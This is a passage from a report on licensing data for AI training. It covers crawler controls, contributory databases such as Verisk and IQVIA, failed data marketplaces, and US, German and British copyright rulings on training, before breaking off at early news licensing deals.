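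A site that blocks crawlers can also lose readers. Google uses one crawler for several purposes, including search, and Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear estimate in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that Google supplies about 88% of the visitors publishers get through other sites. Cloudflare planned to block that crawler from September 2026 on sites that refuse AI training. According to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, it then dropped the plan and now turns the refusal into a robots.txt rule, which is a request and does not block the crawler. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse training, while fewer than 1% refuse search. Google and Apple honour the rule, and Microsoft's Bing plans to do so from early 2027.

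TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reported in November 2026 that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would all honour a single robots.txt entry as a simpler way to opt out of training. The entry governs how they use content but does not keep their crawlers out, so a site cannot detect a breach from its visitor log. The site would have to rely on the same weak tests as the lift company.

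### Whether crawlers comply and pay

TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of requests from AI bots in the second quarter of 2025 bypassed robots.txt, about four times an earlier figure. TollBit sells websites tools for charging bots, so it has an interest in showing that robots.txt fails. PPC Land (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached pages the sites had disallowed. Page fetchers are bots that open a page when a user's question calls for it. The two figures count different things, so they do not show a trend, and neither can include bots that pass for people.

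Some of this is a disagreement about what robots.txt covers. ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher, reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply because a person asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey the file. The 2026 figures do not cover training crawlers, so they are little evidence of whether developers respect a site's refusal to allow training.

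There is much less evidence of payment. A year after starting Pay Per Crawl, Cloudflare began moving to payment by use. Conroy's *Making AI search smarter* explains that a crawler may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare describes its trials with two smaller search companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com, as an experiment and has published no prices for them. *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* (Lohe, 2026) opened a waiting list for a broader system that could charge for any page or dataset behind Cloudflare's network. Weiss and colleagues, who also work for Cloudflare, concede that licensing still happens mostly through individual deals and is unlikely to replace all the revenue that publishers have lost.

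Cloudflare's chief executive says that OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed, which its crawler uses (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). Cloudflare estimates that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed, so these hints save a developer money whether or not it cares about permission.

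In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) propose that AI agents negotiate access and payment for authors. This would make small deals worthwhile, though the two warn that the agents might collude. An author's agent would still need a way to keep out crawlers that refuse to pay.

### Which controls suit which data

| Data | Most suitable control | Main remaining risk |
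|---|---|---|
| Prices or stock levels that change hourly | Interface | The buyer saves the answers |
| Medical or payroll records, if the buyer needs only statistics | Clean room | Several questions together expose one person |
| Address lists | Planted entries | Buyers compare their copies |
| Public web pages | Signals, backed by blocking | Crawlers pass for people |
| Archives for training large models | Contract and choice of buyer | The model keeps what it learned |

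Archives licensed for training have the weakest protection, so their holders need to choose buyers most carefully. Suppose a start-up offers the lift company £500,000 for its reports and a large developer offers £400,000. A leak would cost the lift company £1 million in lost business. The company estimates the chance of a leak at 20% with the start-up, which could not afford to pay damages, and 5% with the large developer. After subtracting the expected loss, the start-up's offer is worth £300,000 and the large developer's is worth £350,000, even if the large developer paid no damages.

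If only two or three developers pass this test, they face little competition and can offer less. Start-ups may have to do without the data or buy it through a broker that the holder trusts. A large developer may still cheat, since it can hide a breach among thousands of projects and outspend a small company in court, but it expects to license many more archives and would find that harder if it were caught. A holder that can keep its data behind an interface has less need to be selective, because a customer that breaks the terms can keep only the answers it has already received.

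## Data licensing before AI: where it became a business and where it failed

Lenders, insurers, shops and pharmacies shared their records with outside firms long before AI developers wanted them, and some of the firms that collect these records now earn billions of dollars a year. Most of these firms run contributory databases, pooling records from many companies and selling the result, often back to the companies that supplied them. Each contributor has to choose and monitor only one recipient, which it deals with year after year.

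### How a contributory database works

Fire insurance shows why competitors might pool their records. Suppose an insurer covers 500 bakeries, each with a 1 in 250 chance of a fire in any year. It should expect two fires a year, but by luck it will see none in about one year out of seven, and four or more about as often. Its own records are therefore a poor guide to what it should charge. If 100 insurers of this size pool their records, they will see about 200 fires a year, and the total will rarely vary from that by more than 15%.

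The pool works roughly like this:

1. Each insurer sends the intermediary a record of every premium and every claim, in an agreed format.
2. The intermediary checks the records and corrects or rejects the faulty ones.
3. It adds up the records from all the insurers, so that a figure describes the bakeries in one state and not one insurer's customers.
4. It sells the results, such as the expected cost of fires per bakery, to the insurers.
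5. The insurers send their next batch of records, and the intermediary updates the results.

Each insurer supplies 1% of the records and benefits from all of them. Its competitors learn what bakeries cost to insure, but not which bakeries it covers or what it charges them, which removes much of the usual fear of helping a rival. The pool does help newcomers, since an insurer that has never covered a bakery could set a sensible premium for one on its first day.

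Credit bureaus need records on individuals rather than totals, because a lender wants to know about a particular applicant. Lenders send the bureau each customer's balance and payments, usually every month. The bureau matches each person's records and sells the combined history to lenders that person applies to. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 limits the use of these histories to decisions about matters such as credit, jobs, insurance and housing. In Britain, lenders have agreed that each may see only the kinds of data it contributes, so a lender must share its own records to see the others'. A lender that stayed out would also attract applicants whom better-informed lenders had turned down.

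Starting a pool is harder than running one. The blog magis describes a cold-start problem. One company's records may be worth little alone, so no single buyer will pay what the holder asks, even if all the buyers together would pay enough for the whole set. An intermediary therefore has to sign up many holders at almost the same time, before it has anything to sell. It can avoid the upfront cost by promising each holder a share of the revenue, but if each takes 10% of sales, five holders leave it with half and ten leave it with nothing.

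### What the contributors receive

American insurers avoided the cold-start problem because they had to report their data anyway. State regulators require them to file statistics on premiums and losses, and in 1971 insurers formed a not-for-profit association, Insurance Services Office, to collect and submit the figures. The association later became Verisk, which has been publicly traded since 2009.

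Insurers sent Verisk about 3.6 billion records in 2025, which it put through some 3,000 quality checks, according to its annual report (*Form 10-K*). Verisk also runs a database of 1.9 billion insurance claims, to which insurers and others add about 193,000 a day. When a driver claims for a dented door, the insurer can search it for earlier claims to other companies involving the same person or car.

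Contributors generally get access to the products that Verisk builds from the pooled records instead of cash, and insurers usually pay a subscription for those products. They can stop contributing but rarely do, probably because they would still need the products and would still have to report to regulators. Verisk's revenue was $3.07 billion in 2025 and $806 million in the second quarter of 2026, up about 4% from the same quarter a year earlier (Verisk 2026). According to Insurance Journal (2026), analysts see little risk of AI displacing the company, partly because its data comes directly from insurers.

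IQVIA, formerly IMS Health, pays for data. It collects sales, prescription and medical records from about 150,000 suppliers, including pharmacies, and receives roughly 120 billion records a year. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, suppliers or trusted third parties remove or encrypt patients' identifying details before delivering data for its market research. In the same filing, IQVIA warns investors that suppliers may raise their prices, restrict what it does with the data or refuse to license it.

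The difference probably comes from who uses the results. An insurer wants the pooled insurance data for itself, so access is a good reward for contributing. A pharmacy has little use for a report on which doctors prescribe a particular heart drug, but the drug's maker finds it useful. ProPublica's *Big Data, Big Pharma, Big Money* (2014) describes how a sales representative can find out before a visit whether the doctor prefers a competitor's product. Pharmacies can therefore sell the records without helping competing pharmacies.

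IQVIA (2026) expects revenue of $17.15 billion to $17.35 billion in 2026, but that includes income from running clinical trials for drug companies, and more than half of its staff work in its research division. The size of the data business is clearer from the accounts of IMS Health, which later merged with a clinical research company to form IQVIA. IMS Health had revenue of $2.4 billion in 2012, of which about 60%, or $1.4 billion, came from selling information.

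IMS and some of its competitors refused to sell ProPublica data on individual doctors at any price. Doctors have objected that pharmacies sell information about their prescribing without asking them. Three states restricted such sales for marketing, but the Supreme Court ruled for the data companies on free-speech grounds in 2011. That year Britain's National Health Service began releasing large amounts of prescribing data at little or no charge, and IMS later told investors that this had reduced demand for its own data.

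Shops are in a similar position to pharmacies. A soup maker knows how many tins it has shipped, but not how many customers have bought or how its competitors are doing. In the 1930s, Nielsen began sending auditors to a sample of shops to count stock. If a shop started the month with 40 tins, received 100 and ended with 30, it had sold 110. Barcodes, which shops began scanning in 1974, made the counting unnecessary because every shop's till recorded the same number for the same tin. NielsenIQ, a separate company since 2021, now runs the business.

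Losing its largest contributor damages a data pool the most, and that company has the least to gain from taking part. Walmart, the largest US retailer, stopped giving Nielsen its sales data in 2001 and did not resume until 2011. In those years Nielsen had to estimate Walmart's sales from households that recorded their purchases.

### Prices and codes that buyers cannot avoid

A stock exchange produces price data as a by-product of trading on its systems and licenses it to brokers, funds and news services. This data suits licensing well because it loses much of its value within minutes (Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas, *Markets for data*, 2020), so a leaked copy does little harm.

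Brokers and exchanges have long disputed the price of this data. Brokers that must find their customers the best available price need to see the prices on every major exchange, and each exchange is the only source of its own. Brokers argue that this makes each exchange a monopolist. The exchanges reply that they compete for trades, so one that overcharged for data would lose traders to another. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets, ruled that two exchanges had failed to justify some of their data fees. A federal appeals court threw out the ruling in 2020 because the law did not allow brokers to challenge the fees in that way. The court did not decide whether the fees were reasonable.

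Customers also complain that licensing terms are complex. Exchanges commonly charge one fee for showing prices on a screen and another for feeding them into a program. WatersTechnology's *Despite New Approaches, Industry Still Divided Over Data Licensing*, published during the Covid-19 pandemic, describes customers still arguing with suppliers over such terms while they needed more data and faced possible budget cuts.

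Most American and Canadian securities have a nine-character code, called a CUSIP, that distinguishes one share or bond from every other. A CUSIP contains very little information, and anyone can copy it. But trading records, fund reports and settlement systems all use CUSIPs, so no firm can switch to a different code on its own. CUSIP Global Services, which runs the system for the American Bankers Association, requires firms that use many of the codes to buy a licence.

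In 2011 Standard & Poor's, which then ran the service, gave the European Commission a commitment to stop charging European banks for using the international version of the American codes. Investment firms filed an antitrust case in New York in 2022. WatersTechnology reports that, because of the licences, American retirement firms use a mixture of identifiers to stay within the rules, which causes problems for investment advisers.

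Contributory databases can acquire the same power over buyers. After IMS merged with a competitor, British authorities obtained undertakings from it in 1999 to license its prescription data on reasonable terms, publish a price list and sign no exclusive contracts with pharmacists. Exclusive contracts would have prevented anyone else from building a second database.

### Listings shared within a trade

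American property brokers pool their listings in several hundred local databases called multiple listing services. A broker who lists a house there shows it to every other member, any of whom may have a buyer. Members therefore gain directly from contributing, much as insurers do.

Outsiders find the listings expensive and difficult to license, according to magis. Each database covers a small area and has its own rules about who may use the data and how. A shared technical standard has made the listings easier to combine, but a company that wants national coverage still has to sign a licence with each service. If there are 500 services and each licence takes $5,000 of legal work, the company will spend $2.5 million before paying any licence fees.

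*Licensing Geographic Data and Services* (2004), a National Research Council report for the US government, describes how deals can collapse when data is useful only in combination and has many owners, because each owner may hold out for more than its share of the combined value. A merger, joint venture or consortium can solve this, but brokers have little reason to form one for the benefit of outsiders.

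Brokers restrict access because someone with all the listings could open a competing service. An economist studying house prices poses no such threat, but magis argues that listing services struggle to tell the two apart. A service that cannot control how buyers use the data cannot safely offer the economist a low price, and fees of hundreds of thousands of dollars exclude many harmless users. This is one blogger's account, and large property websites do get the listings. Still, many outsiders cannot get the data, even though its holders have already paid to pool and standardise it.

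### Why general marketplaces stayed small

A general data marketplace is a website where many sellers offer all kinds of datasets to many buyers. Koutroumpis and colleagues compare it with other ways of trading data, using criteria that the economist Alvin Roth developed for judging markets. A good market offers a wide choice of trading partners at a low cost per deal. It is also safe, meaning sellers cannot easily misdescribe their goods and buyers cannot easily misuse them.

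| Arrangement | Example | Choice of partners | Cost of a deal | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, one buyer | A contract negotiated with a broker | Low | High | High |
| One seller, many buyers | Exchange prices sent through an interface | High | Low | Low |
| Many suppliers, one collector | Waze, a traffic app that uses drivers' locations | High | Low | Varies |
| Many sellers, many buyers | A general marketplace | High in principle | Low | Low |

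Two companies that negotiate a contract expect to deal with each other again, which discourages cheating even when it couldn't be proved in court. Strangers trading on a website don't have that expectation. The seller may not know where its data came from, and the buyer may pass the data on. They may also meet on the site and then trade elsewhere to avoid its fee. Screening every dataset would help, but datasets vary so widely in format and content that it is too expensive. Good sellers therefore stay away, and buyers find little data worth buying.

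Koutroumpis and colleagues conclude that data markets can be large with little control over what happens to the data after sale, or small with more control. They make exceptions for data that goes out of date within minutes and for personal data that is valuable only when combined with millions of other records. They found no lasting legal "eBay for data", where many sellers trade with many buyers. The only thriving marketplaces of this kind were on the dark web, where criminals trade stolen records and presumably care less about control because they have no rights in the data to protect.

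They make a conceptual argument and do not measure trade, but Microsoft's experience fits it. The company ran the Azure DataMarket alongside its cloud business, so it had a well-known name and plenty of potential customers. It closed the marketplace in March 2017 after seven years of poor results.

*A Survey of Data Marketplaces and Their Business Models* (Azcoitia and Laoutaris, 2022) identified 180 companies and projects that traded data online and studied 97 of them in depth, using what those 97 published about themselves. Almost half were less than about five years old, and 40% had fewer than 20 employees. There were 25 specialised marketplaces, for fields such as cars or energy, and 13 general ones.

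Most products on the general marketplaces were free. Many came from public agencies, and the marketplaces seem to have listed them to attract visitors. Only 10,860 products had a price, roughly 0.5% or 5% of those examined, depending on which of the survey's two totals is used (almost two million or about 210,000). Some sellers uploaded only an outdated sample and sent buyers to their own websites, so the marketplace earned nothing from those sales.

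Azcoitia and Laoutaris did find that Amazon's data marketplace and Datarade both grew by more than 50% in 2021, though a count of listings is a poor measure of how much buyers spend. Most agreements were still private deals between two companies. Some platforms, such as the data storage company Snowflake, avoided having to attract buyers and sellers from nothing by adding data trading to software that customers already used. Caruso, a marketplace for data from cars, required buyers to become shareholders, which makes it look rather like the association that insurers founded in 1971.

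China has probably tried hardest to make general marketplaces work. Since 2015 local governments have backed dozens of data exchanges, which should make trading safer by checking sellers' documents, registering products and recording trades. The managers of the first exchange, in Guiyang, forecast trade of 10 billion yuan a day within a few years. By 2021 Chinese newspapers were reporting that its target was 100 million yuan for a whole year.

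Trade has grown since then. China's National Data Administration estimated that the country's data market exceeded 160 billion yuan (about $22 billion) in 2024, of which a little over 30 billion, or about a fifth, went through exchanges. That share overstates how much business the exchanges attract, because it includes deals that the parties arranged elsewhere and then registered.

### What the successful businesses had in common

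A standard record allows an intermediary to combine data from different companies. Tins of soup have barcodes, medicines have official product codes, and insurers report in a format that regulators accept. Invoices between businesses have no comparable standard. They are scattered among many companies and need a lot of work before anyone can analyse them, and magis notes that hardly anyone sells such data, although it would clearly be useful.

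The buyers also needed data on the whole market. A lender that checks only half of an applicant's debts may lend to someone who cannot repay, and a soup maker cannot calculate its market share from one supermarket's sales. A pool of data is therefore worth more than its parts, and a website that lists datasets separately does not replace it. The National Research Council suggests standard contracts, central marketplaces and blanket licences as ways to make information deals cheaper. Under a blanket licence, one fee covers a whole collection, as when a nightclub pays a music-rights organisation instead of each songwriter. A contributory database similarly sells access to a whole collection, whereas a marketplace customer who needs 40 datasets has to evaluate and buy each one.

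Contributors trusted the intermediary because it did not compete with them. Verisk does not sell home insurance, and IQVIA does not run a chain of pharmacies. If the largest insurer had offered to pool its competitors' records, the competitors would probably have refused, whatever it promised about confidentiality.

Finally, the buyers needed the data repeatedly. Last year's repair costs are a poor basis for this year's premiums, so insurers keep subscribing. A company that misused the data would lose access to the next update. Subscription revenue also pays for the intermediary's cleaning and checking, which a single sale might not cover.

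These conditions come from businesses that survived, so they may not be enough to make a new one succeed. A pool also needs something to bring in its first contributors, which for American insurers was largely the reporting laws. Koutroumpis and colleagues mention a modern British equivalent, the Insurance Fraud Register, which only members of the insurers' trade association can use. They add that such collectives do not seem easy to set up.

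Parcel delivery appears to meet all four conditions. Every carrier records the address, time and result of each delivery attempt. An online shop choosing a carrier needs figures for all of them, updated every few months. A neutral firm could pool the records and report how often parcels arrive late in each area. But the carrier with the best records would have the least reason to join, and without it the figures would be worth much less to the shops.

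## Whether AI developers need a licence to train

AI developers can copy much of what they want from the open web, whereas an insurer can see its competitors' claims only by joining the pool. If the law lets developers train on those copies, they will pay a data holder only for what copying does not give them, such as pages behind a paywall, cleaner files, regular updates or protection from lawsuits.

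### Paying for a licence or risking a lawsuit

Suppose a publisher has 50,000 gardening articles on its public website and offers a developer a licence to train on them. The developer could copy the articles for almost nothing, but it thinks there is a 50% chance that the publisher would sue. Defending the case would cost $1 million, and losing would cost another $10 million in damages. If the developer thinks it has a 30% chance of losing, the expected cost of copying is 50% × ($1 million + 30% × $10 million), or $2 million. It would pay up to $2 million for a licence if the articles are worth at least that much to it. If they are worth only $1 million, it would pay at most $1 million, and without a licence it would leave the articles out rather than copy them.

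| Chance that the developer loses in court | Expected cost of copying without a licence |
|---|---|
| 0% | $0.5 million |
| 30% | $2 million |
| 60% | $3.5 million |
| 100% | $5.5 million |

The articles would improve the model equally in every row, so the price depends largely on what the developer expects a judge to decide. Even a developer sure of winning would pay something to avoid a court case, but a publisher sure of losing would rarely sue, so the figure in the first row would fall towards zero. The publisher could then charge only for extras, such as its original files. If those files would save the developer's engineers $100,000 of work stripping out menus and adverts, the licence would be worth about $100,000.

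Small holders are in a weaker position. In the United States, owners who register a work in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Other owners can recover only what they can prove they lost or the infringer gained, which may not cover a lawyer's fees. A blogger who never registered her work can hardly threaten a developer, even if she is legally in the right. Class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many, reduce this disadvantage. The risk of a lawsuit is real, at least for larger holders' material. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright cases in that month alone.

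### Fair use and its four factors

Developers in the United States mainly rely on fair use, the rule that permits some uses of copyrighted work without a licence. Judges decide it case by case, weighing four factors that Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) list from the Copyright Act:

1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial use counts against the copier, while a *transformative* use, meaning one with a new purpose or character, counts in the copier's favour.
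2. The nature of the work. Courts allow more copying of factual works than of fiction.
3. The amount copied, compared with the whole work.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work.

The second factor favours the developer because the gardening articles are largely factual. The third may favour the publisher because the developer copies them whole, though courts accept this if the purpose requires it. The first and fourth factors have mattered most in the AI cases. The developer will argue under the first that it uses the articles to teach a model how language and gardening work, whereas the publisher's readers want advice about roses. The publisher will argue under the fourth that those readers now ask the model instead.

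### Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence

Ross Intelligence was a start-up that wanted to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court decision. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, so Ross paid a contractor for training material. The contractor produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, graded from great to irrelevant. The contractor's writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions.

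On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that copyright protected the 2,243 headnotes at issue and that Ross's use of them was not fair use.

Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote, since the product returned only passages from public court decisions. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, explains why the argument failed. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a tool with much the same purpose. Ross could have written its questions from some ten million free court decisions, but using the headnotes was quicker, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". The second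 fair use factor slightly favoured Ross. The third went against Ross even though it took a tiny share of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, because it didn't need any of them. The fourth went against Ross because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

The ruling protects a company that refuses to license its data to a rival, but it may not help one that wants to license to a chatbot developer. Ross's system generated no text of its own, and the court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case. Still, lawyers expect plaintiffs to use the ruling's reasoning in chatbot cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross shut its service in 2021 but has asked all the court's judges to rehear the appeal, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

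### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over its use of books. Anthropic had bought printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, held that training on books was fair use, and so was scanning the books Anthropic had bought, but keeping the pirated library was not.

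Anthropic then settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement in US history according to *How Kadrey seeks to become Bartz II* (2025), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a lawyer's blog that tracks these cases. The court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026). The settlement covers roughly 480,000 works, which works out to about $3,100 each. Far fewer works qualified than Anthropic had downloaded, partly because the class included only books whose owners had registered them in time.

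The risk of a much larger award explains why Anthropic paid so much to settle after the court ruled in its favour on training. If a jury had found the piracy wilful and awarded the maximum for 480,000 works, Anthropic would have owed $72 billion. A 2% chance of that is an expected cost of $1.44 billion, about as much as the settlement.

The settlement resolves past claims and gives no permission for future training, so the $3,100 is not the price of a licence. Under Alsup's reasoning, a licence would cost much less, because a developer that buys a second-hand book for $10 and scans it owes the author nothing more. A licence to train on that book would therefore be worth little more to the developer than the cost of buying and scanning it. An author could charge more if the developer could not buy the book or feared that another judge would disagree with Alsup.

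### Kadrey v. Meta

Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same San Francisco court, disagreed with parts of that reasoning two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (N.D. California, 2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta had at first discussed spending up to $100 million on book licences, but found them slow to negotiate and learned that publishers often did not hold the necessary rights. It then downloaded the books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer pirated copies. The authors said that none of them had ever licensed a book for AI training or been asked to.

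Chhabria also found the training highly transformative, but he ruled for Meta because the authors had given him no evidence linking Llama to lost book sales, as the law firm MWE notes. He thought a better-prepared plaintiff might often win by showing *market dilution*, meaning that a model floods the market with new works that compete with the old ones without copying them. Alsup had rejected this idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing authors. The two judges also disagreed on whether getting the books from pirate sources defeats fair use, according to Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs is*.

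The ruling is therefore less reassuring for developers than its result suggests. Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, warns that the decision depended on the record before the judge and advises plaintiffs to build evidence of dilution. A publisher that expects to have such evidence can hold out for a higher fee.

The case is unfinished. The authors asked to appeal early, but in July 2026 Chhabria told them to wait until everything could be appealed together, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Their remaining claim is that Meta distributed pirated books as well as copying them, because it allegedly downloaded them by torrenting, a method in which each user's computer also passes pieces of the file to others. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026) gives 25 February 2027 as the hearing date for this claim.

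### The OpenAI cases and the government's two opinions

A larger case may soon matter more than any of these. In April 2025 a judicial panel sent a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those by *The New York Times* and the Authors Guild, to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that by early November Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders but had not yet ruled.

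The publishers assert 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. If each one qualified for separate statutory damages, the minimum award would be $8.1 billion.

The Department of Justice filed a statement on 4 September urging Stein to find that training is fair use. The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, had taken a view less favourable to developers in a May 2025 report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), the Office concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. The Office thought that a developer goes beyond fair use if it uses vast numbers of works commercially to produce content that competes with them, especially if it got the works illegally. It accepted the dilution argument and recommended letting licensing develop without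 government intervention. Neither the statement nor the report binds Stein.

Evidence of dilution may be hard to produce. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*, reports that in October Stein excluded a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had requested the exclusion, complaining that the study's author did not disclose a funding conflict. The author denies having one, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the request.

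Stein could also treat training and live access differently. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told him that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If he agrees, licences to train on public text would lose much of their value, but licences for live access would not.

### Europe and Britain

A 2019 EU directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (analysing it by computer) unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine works even if the owner objects. A commercial developer therefore needs a licence only from owners who have objected in the right form.

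German courts have done the most to clarify this. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had compiled links to billions of captioned images for AI training. A Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION in December 2025. His picture agency's website had banned automated copying in ordinary prose, and the court did not accept that software in 2021 could have recognised the ban as a reservation of rights.

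In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that this was a form of copying, and that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover it. The decision was open to appeal. It gives songwriters a reason to ask developers to buy a licence even if they never reserved their rights, but only for text that a model can reproduce.

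A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached nearly the opposite view of what a model contains. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The court rejected its remaining argument, that the model was itself an infringing copy, because the model does not store the pictures. Getty later got permission to appeal.

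Britain's exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a commercial developer that trained there would probably need licences, but it can avoid this by training elsewhere. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent similar avoidance by requiring providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright holders' reservations, even if they train outside the EU.

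### The circularity dispute

A developer that trains without a licence saves a fee, and the owner will say that it has lost one. American courts disagree about whether this loss is a harm under the fourth factor. The developers argue that counting it would be circular:

1. The fourth factor counts harm only to markets that copyright reserves for the owner.
2. A lost training fee is such a harm only if copyright reserves training for the owner.
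3. Copyright reserves training for the owner only if training is not fair use.
4. The court is counting the harm in order to decide whether training is fair use.

On this view, a court that counts the lost licence fee as harm assumes its conclusion. The owner would also win the fourth fair-use factor every time, because any copier could have paid something. For example, a critic who quotes two lines of a novel in a hostile review pays the novelist nothing, but the lost fee doesn't make the review unfair. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both accepted this argument, though they disagreed about dilution.

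Owners reply that ignoring the fee is circular too, since it assumes that training is fair. They add that it rewards copying, because if all developers copy without paying, nobody sells licences, and developers can then cite the lack of licences as proof that they harmed no market. Owners want courts to ask whether people sell such licences, or soon could. A federal appeals court in New York took this approach in 1994, when Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles for their files. A clearing house was already selling photocopying licences, so the court counted the lost fees as harm to the market. It limited the principle to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed".

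The Association of American Publishers and its allies make a similar case to Stein, arguing that licensing for AI is already practical. In the Ross appeal, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity argued that a market in training licences existed. Ross said there could be no such market because nobody else used headnotes for AI, but Thomson Reuters had used them to train its own search tool.

The lower court in that case had sided with the owner, reasoning that harm to "a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). It is less clear how much weight the appeals court gave this. Mills quotes the appeals court as calling the market for training on headnotes "rapidly developing". Brinsa's fuller account of the fourth factor focuses on Ross's attempt to replace Westlaw, which is a harm whether or not anyone sells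 training licences. Brinsa's account is safer to rely on, because Mills wrongly says that the court affirmed the Bartz ruling.

Developers can reasonably argue that existing deals do not show that they need permission to train. A developer may buy a licence to avoid a lawsuit it expects to win, as in the first row of the table, or to get clean files and updates along with the permission. But if courts treat deals as evidence of a market, developers have a reason not to sign any. According to filings in the Meta case, one employee worried that licensing a single book would undermine the company's fair use defence.

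The New York appeals court limited the Texaco principle in 2006, in a case about an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. The publisher had reproduced seven concert images at a small size after failing to agree on a fee. The court found this use transformative and refused to count the lost fee, even though the publisher had been willing to pay one. Both precedents bind Stein. Together they suggest that a lost training fee counts unless the training is transformative, so the argument about the fourth factor may depend mostly on the first.

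That is a problem for owners, because both judges who have ruled on chatbot-style models found the training highly transformative. Owners probably have a better chance if they argue harms that do not depend on licence fees. If AI-written guides take a fifth of the gardening publisher's readers, the publisher loses their subscriptions and the related advertising, even if no one has ever sold a training licence. If a court rejected fair use for that reason, developers would need licences, and the publisher could charge for them.

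### Data that developers cannot copy

Fair use excuses some copying, but it does not oblige anyone to share their data. The lift company's repair reports are on its own servers, and a developer that broke in to get them could face criminal charges, however transformative its model. Getting around a refusal by milder means can also count against a company in court. Brinsa recounts that Ross tried to enter Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms, and the judges said this counted against Ross if good faith matters to fair use.

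When the developer cannot copy the reports, the price no longer depends on its fear of a lawsuit. The developer will pay up to the value the reports would add to its model, and the lift company will accept any fee that covers its costs and risks. A final ruling that training is fair use would leave this bargain unchanged or might improve it for the lift company, because every developer could then use the same public text for free and would have more reason to look for data that its competitors could not get.

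Copyright could still matter if the reports leaked, because the contract binds the developer that bought them but not a stranger who obtains a copy. The lift company could sue the stranger for infringement only over the parts with enough original writing to be protected by copyright, and the stranger could claim fair use. For the bare readings and dates, the company would have to rely on trade secret law.

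## Licences for published and user-written content

Since 2023, AI developers have paid for some published and user-written content, although anyone can read most news articles and forum posts online and American courts disagree about when developers may train on them without permission. The sellers include news publishers, image libraries, academic publishers and sites such as Reddit, whose users write the content.

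### From one archive to 400 publications

In July 2023 the Associated Press, a news agency, licensed part of its text archive to OpenAI, a deal that Jurcys and Fenwick describe as groundbreaking. The German publisher Axel Springer then signed a licence with OpenAI for a reported $13 million a year over three years, while *The New York Times* sued the company. According to the business news site Quartz, the largest disclosed content licence is still the one News Corp, publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, signed with OpenAI in May 2024.

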